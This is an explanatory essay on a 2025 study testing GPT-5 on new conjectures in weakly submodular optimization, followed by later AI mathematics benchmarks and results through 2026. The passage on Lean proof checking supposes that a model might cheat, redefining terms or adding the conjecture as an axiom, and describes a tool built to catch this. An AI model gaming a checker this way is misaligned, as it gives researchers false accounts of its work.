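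After 10 minutes and 43 seconds, GPT-5 proposed nearly the algorithm Feldman and Karbasi had in mind. In each round, the algorithm scores every remaining element by how much it alone would add to the current solution. It then finds the set with the highest total score that can join the solution without violating either matroid constraint, and adds a random member of that set. GPT-5 claimed a guarantee of (γ/(γ + 2))², or 1/25 for γ = 0.5. The old ratio for one matroid can be written (γ/(γ + 1))², so the new one looks like what one would expect after adding a second matroid.

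The proof tracks how much of the best solution remains as the algorithm runs. With one matroid, a best solution of k elements loses at most one per round, so at least k − i remain after i rounds. With two matroids, a new element can displace two, as sending Ann to job 2 did, so only k − 2i may remain. If the best plan pairs ten workers with ten jobs, three rounds that each displace two pairings leave 4, but GPT-5 used the one-matroid count, which gives 7.

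This miscount makes GPT-5's central lemma false. If the ten pairings are equally valuable and their values add up, the four survivors hold 40% of the value, below the lemma's minimum of 64%. GPT-5 argued that each pairing disappears in the first round with probability at most 1 in 10, because it belongs to at least one of the groups that a random choice might displace. But belonging to at least one group makes the probability at least 1 in 10, and it is 2 in 10 for a pairing that belongs to two.

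GPT-5 also reversed an exchange. Its construction shows that a new element u can enter the best solution if two old elements leave. GPT-5 then argued as though those two elements could replace u in the algorithm's highest-scoring set, which does not follow. Feldman and Karbasi point out that the exchange was unnecessary. What remains of the best solution is itself a set that fits, so its total score cannot exceed that of the highest-scoring set. This gives a stronger inequality, without the factor of one half that GPT-5 introduced here and carried into its final ratio.

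The algorithm also needs a repair. GPT-5 had it run for as many rounds as the largest allowed set has elements, but it can get stuck after half of them. In the earlier example, once Ann has job 2, Ben has nothing left to do, although the best plan has two assignments. Stopping when nothing more fits solves this.

Correcting the count does not finish the proof. Feldman and Karbasi still think that the algorithm may have an interesting guarantee, but after studying GPT-5's answer they no longer have a clear conjecture about what it is. They do not explain the difficulty, but one possible reason is that weakly submodular functions allow pairs like the left and right shoe, so the remaining value depends on which elements are removed as well as how many.

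### Did GPT-5 fail because it had to combine papers?

Feldman and Karbasi suggest that GPT-5 struggles when a proof must combine ideas from different places, but their description of this varies across the paper. In the abstract, they apply it to Problem 4, which needed results from two papers. In the introduction, they say that Problems 4 and 5 both required combining proof techniques, and in the conclusion they say that both required insights from at least two papers.

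The five problems give this explanation little support. GPT-5 nearly solved Problem 2, which also came with two papers, and failed on Problem 5, which came with only one. On Problem 4, GPT-5 did combine its sources, taking the lemma from one and the gain per round from the other. The combination failed because the lemma does not apply to weakly submodular functions. The expected solution needs less synthesis because it takes only the definition of m from Mualem and Feldman.

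Difficulty is another confounder. Feldman and Karbasi describe Problems 1 to 3 as the easier ones in their abstract, and Problem 5 turned out to be hard for them too. Separating the two explanations would require problems of similar difficulty, some with one source paper and some with two.

A simpler account, which fits all five answers at least as well, is that GPT-5 reused steps from its sources without checking that their conditions still held. This did little harm in Problems 1 to 3, where the essential steps remained valid, but in Problems 4 and 5 they did not. Five answers are too few to establish either account.

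Feldman and Karbasi also warn that both wrong proofs at first looked plausible, even convincing, and that only a detailed check revealed deep flaws. They call this a central limitation and perhaps a danger. Both answers looked careful, with named lemmas, comparisons with known cases, and a clean final formula of the expected shape. A reader who checked only the special cases could easily have accepted the result for Problem 4.

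### Where the two problems stand

As of early December 2026, arXiv seems to have no solution to either problem, by people or by AI, and no rerun of the five prompts on a newer model. The short argument above gives an improvement for Problem 4, but the best possible guarantee remains unknown. Problem 5 appears to be completely open.

For one matroid, the 2017 paper had left open whether the plain greedy algorithm, without random choices, also guarantees a constant share of the best value. Feldman and Ward (2026) proved in *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint* that it has no such guarantee for any γ below 1. In their example, a solution can include only one of two elements. Greedy takes the one worth more at first, but the other would have made all the later elements more valuable. As the number of elements n grows, the best value grows like log n, while greedy's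 value stays below a constant.

A month later, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Weak Submodularity Meets Matroids* that, for fixed γ below 1, greedy's guarantee falls like 1/√r, up to a constant factor, where r is the size of the largest allowed set. Making r four times as large roughly halves the guarantee.

A better algorithm for one matroid also exists now. *Poisson Exchange Beyond Submodularity* (Fu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) improves on the 2017 ratio for every γ, raising it from 0.11 to about 0.24 at γ = 0.5. The algorithm repeatedly swaps one element for another, and its analysis relies on the one-for-one exchange that fails with two matroids. The paper's table of known guarantees has no entry for two matroids. The nearest result may be one that Feldman and Ward cite for a narrower class of functions, in which the gain from any single element can grow only by a limited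 factor as others are added. For that class, greedy does guarantee a constant share under several matroids.

Since GPT-5's failures in 2025, Feldman has used a later model for harder work in the same field. *Stronger Hardness for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (Feldman and Kuhnle, October 2026) lowered the upper bound on the fraction of the optimal value that any efficient algorithm can guarantee for non-monotone submodular functions under a matroid constraint. The bound fell from about 0.478 to 8/17, or about 0.471, the first such improvement in 15 years. GPT-5.6-Sol found the underlying example during a long automated search, and Feldman and Kuhnle checked the mathematics and wrote the paper themselves.

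## How the paper was read, and what later tests on open problems found

Feldman and Karbasi concluded that GPT-5 "may represent an early step" toward models that will eventually pass the Gödel Test. They set no pass mark, but they evidently thought three nearly correct proofs out of five fell short. They also asked readers not to take their findings out of context.

Some accounts of the paper went further. On 25 September 2025, three days after it appeared, the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan announced that GPT-5 had passed the test. It quoted Bubeck on how long doctoral students need for such problems. Comparing working times overstates the advantage of a model whose proofs may be wrong, because it leaves out the time specialists need to check them. Feldman and Karbasi found the checking so slow that they limited the test to five problems and one model.

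Scholars also misreported the trial. Salim (2025), in *Accelerating mathematical research with language models*, wrote that GPT-5-pro had solved three of five open questions. Feldman and Karbasi name only GPT-5, while Bubeck used GPT-5-pro. "Open question" also suggests a problem that people have tried and failed to solve, whereas these conjectures were meant to be easy. In Salim's own experiment, GPT-5-pro suggested the key idea for a result in convex analysis, but its direct attempts at a proof were mostly wrong, and Salim had to complete the argument.

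Feldman and Karbasi wrote the conjectures themselves and printed GPT-5's proofs with the mistakes left in. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) misdescribed the study in *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning*. They wrote that it examined whether models can help to discover conjectures, and that Feldman and Karbasi removed GPT-5's incorrect steps and supplied the missing arguments. Such repairs would have made it impossible to tell how much GPT-5 had done alone.

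### The Erdős problems of October 2025

A few weeks later, OpenAI got into more serious trouble over the word "open". Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website cataloguing the many unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On 12 October 2025, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bubeck posted that GPT-5-pro had "solved" one of them by finding that someone had already solved it 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke, a mathematician, then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, restated this as a claim that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems.

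The Decoder reported that Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. OpenAI's researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake. Finding existing solutions to problems listed as open was already routine. Quanta Magazine counted 111 problems that moved from "open" to "solved" on the site between January 2024 and August 2025, including some that people had solved years earlier.

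Feldman and Karbasi published the prompts, the complete answers and the failures, which gave readers much more evidence than a short post would. But like Bloom, they could have missed an earlier proof. GPT-5 is good at finding scattered papers, so it might have helped them look for earlier versions of their conjectures.

### How the paper fares on five common weaknesses

By 2026, AI companies were announcing solutions to well-known open problems, and mathematicians were asking what such announcements prove. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) list five weaknesses in this kind of evidence. Four come from a lecture Tao gave at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians.

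Tao's main complaint is that companies announce successes and leave out failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Feldman and Karbasi avoid this problem by reporting all five problems and devoting much of the paper to the two that GPT-5 got wrong.

Companies also often leave out the cost and the number of attempts. Feldman and Karbasi give the thinking time for each of GPT-5's seven replies, about 37 minutes in total, but not the cost or how many times they ran each prompt. The number of runs matters because a model's best answer out of several can be much better than its typical one.

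Tao also objects that readers cannot tell how much mathematicians helped. In this case they can, because the paper prints the original prompts and both follow-ups. However, choosing the source papers was also expert help, since it meant GPT-5 did not have to search the literature for a method that might work.

Feldman and Karbasi could not rule out overlap with existing literature, which is harder to assess. One of them recalls a speaker presenting a solution to a conjecture at a conference around 2010. A senior colleague interrupted to say it had been solved by Russian mathematicians in the 1960s. The speaker replied, "I would have been surprised if it wasn't," and carried on.

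Adamczewski and Bloom add the lack of comparison between models to Tao's list, and the paper does poorly on this point. Feldman and Karbasi tested only GPT-5 and guessed that its rivals would do about as well. Cao and colleagues give some reason to doubt that, although they tested textbook exercises rather than open conjectures. They gave four models 253 exercises from a textbook on randomized algorithms. GPT-5-Thinking proved 47% correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released a week after the Gödel Test paper appeared, proved 66%.

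### Letting a computer check the proofs

Feldman and Karbasi tested only one model on a small number of problems because they checked the proofs by hand. A proof assistant such as Lean removes most of this work. The model writes its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, theorems already proved and a few standard axioms. To use a theorem, the model must prove that its conditions hold, so Lean would have rejected GPT-5's misapplication of a lemma in Problem 4.

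A model might still cheat, for example by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or by adding the conjecture as an axiom. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this with a program called Comparator, which can check a thousand proofs with little more human effort than one. It moves the submitted code out of the model's working environment, confirms that the theorem is identical to a trusted copy, and reruns the whole proof through the kernel.

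People still have to check that the Lean version of a conjecture matches the one they meant. A model can also find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument needs standard results that Lean's library lacks. The conjecture must also be fixed in advance, and a test that accepts only a proof of that conjecture or of its negation would have scored GPT-5's correct answer to Problem 2 as zero.

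### Three later tests

First Proof, a project started by mathematicians in 2026, is the closest in design to the Gödel Test. Its problems came up in the contributors' own research, and its referees read proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. But the contributors had already found short proofs and kept them unpublished. If Feldman and Karbasi had tried to prove their conjectures before the test, they would have discovered that the one for Problem 2 was false and that Problem 5 was hard.

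In the first round, in February, entrants had a week to run their models on ten problems. The models solved more than half, with varying degrees of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes "limited human supervision", including some suggestions about what to retry. For the second round, in June, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty referees marked 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them, and at least one system passed on 7 of the 10 problems, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. The referees could ask for minor or major revisions, much as Feldman and Karbasi could call a proof nearly correct. Testing each new system this way requires another round of refereeing.

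*OEIS Open*, from August 2026, is larger but lacks that flexibility. Its 492 conjectures come from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, or 30%, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5 and 22% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Successes cost between $6 and $10 on average. On a random subset of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200, the best model, Claude Fable 5, resolved 44%.

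Many of these conjectures were probably as neglected as those in the Gödel Test. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and for 47% the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. The results therefore show that models could settle many small questions cheaply, but they provide little evidence of how models handle problems that experts have worked on for years. *OEIS Open* also found that access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference. The attachments may still have helped GPT-5 in 2025, since its prompts referred to them directly.

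Adamczewski and Bloom chose much harder problems. Bloom went through 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026 and picked those he judged most interesting and difficult, which gave 68 conjectures. If a person solved any of them, the solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two. The other four models, two older ones from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, resolved none.

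One of the two successes concerns coloring a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them, so that no line joins two points of the same color. Suppose that any n points of a graph need only two colors once a few of the lines between them are removed, and that the number of lines to remove grows very slowly with n. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole graph might still need infinitely many colors, however slow the growth. GPT-6 Astra proved that three colors are always enough if the growth is slow enough.

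Further attempts with larger budgets brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five. One of the additional three was perhaps the oldest open Erdős problem, from 1931. It asks how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if no two different selections from them have the same sum. Powers of two have this property, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 for n = 4, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the maximum must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set of n numbers has a maximum below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

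The success rates of these tests depend heavily on who chose the problems and why. *FrontierMath Erdős* also excludes every problem that AI had solved by August 2026, including the famous unit distance conjecture in geometry, which an OpenAI model had disproved in May. GPT-6 Astra's 3% is therefore its success rate on the hard problems that were left.

### The results of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reported that they concern 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 the model had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems it tried.

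One paper in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width.

OpenAI disclosed more with its October release than it had in August. In August it published ten results and put the cost of each at under $2,000, but Willison (2026) noticed that it did not say how many problems the model had failed on. In October it gave the number of problems tried and an average computing time, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI produced almost all the results with one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). But Leech and colleagues note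 that it published the prompts for only ten of them. Feldman and Karbasi's small paper is still more open about its prompts.

Another result came from theoretical computer science, Feldman's field. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both proofs have Lean versions. The determinant and the permanent of a table of numbers are the same sum of products, except that half the determinant's terms have a minus sign. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the table. The question had been open since the late 1970s. Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), called the result the year's most important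 in computational complexity so far.

### Does the 2025 diagnosis still fit?

Feldman and Karbasi thought that GPT-5's main obstacle was combining ideas from different sources. Their five problems gave little support for this view, and it does not describe the models of late 2026, which seem to be good at combining existing ideas. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, classes most AI advances as either counterexamples or new uses of existing techniques that experts had not known about or had not thought to try.

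In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers gave a different account of where models do well. He wrote that they know a great deal of mathematics and are fast enough to try many approaches that a person would dismiss as unlikely to work. Experts who study an AI solution are often amazed at first, then realize that a specialist with the right small hint could have found it. Gowers suspected that people kept an advantage on problems with too many possible approaches to try, where success depends on judging early which are worth pursuing.

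GPT-5 had only one of these advantages in the Gödel Test, its knowledge. It produced each proof in minutes, with no program to reject false steps and make it try again. Later results suggest that these limits seriously hurt its performance. In the additional *FrontierMath Erdős* runs, GPT-6 Astra proved two of the conjectures in only one of three attempts each. GPT-5 might have done better on Problem 4 with more attempts and a way to detect the misapplied lemma, although nobody seems to have tried this.

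The 2025 warning about convincing but wrong arguments held up better, at least until the summer of 2026. When Gowers discussed open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, it often proposed approaches that sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. It could also claim five times in a row to have reduced a problem to a narrower question, without obvious progress. Checking a proof in Lean would catch errors in it, but Lean can't show that an approach is unlikely to lead to a proof.

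Gowers expected his observations to become outdated quickly, and one of them has. He noted that the most famous AI results were nearly all examples or counterexamples, but counterexamples make up only 21% of OpenAI's October results, and VP ≠ VNP is a statement about every possible method of a certain kind. He also said it would be a sign that models had caught up with people on a much wider class of problems if they produced proofs whose methods are new, surprising and hard to find by accident, but seem natural in hindsight. Lean cannot test for these qualities, and Adamczewski and Bloom expect that experts will need time to tell the new ideas in AI proofs from repackaged old ones.
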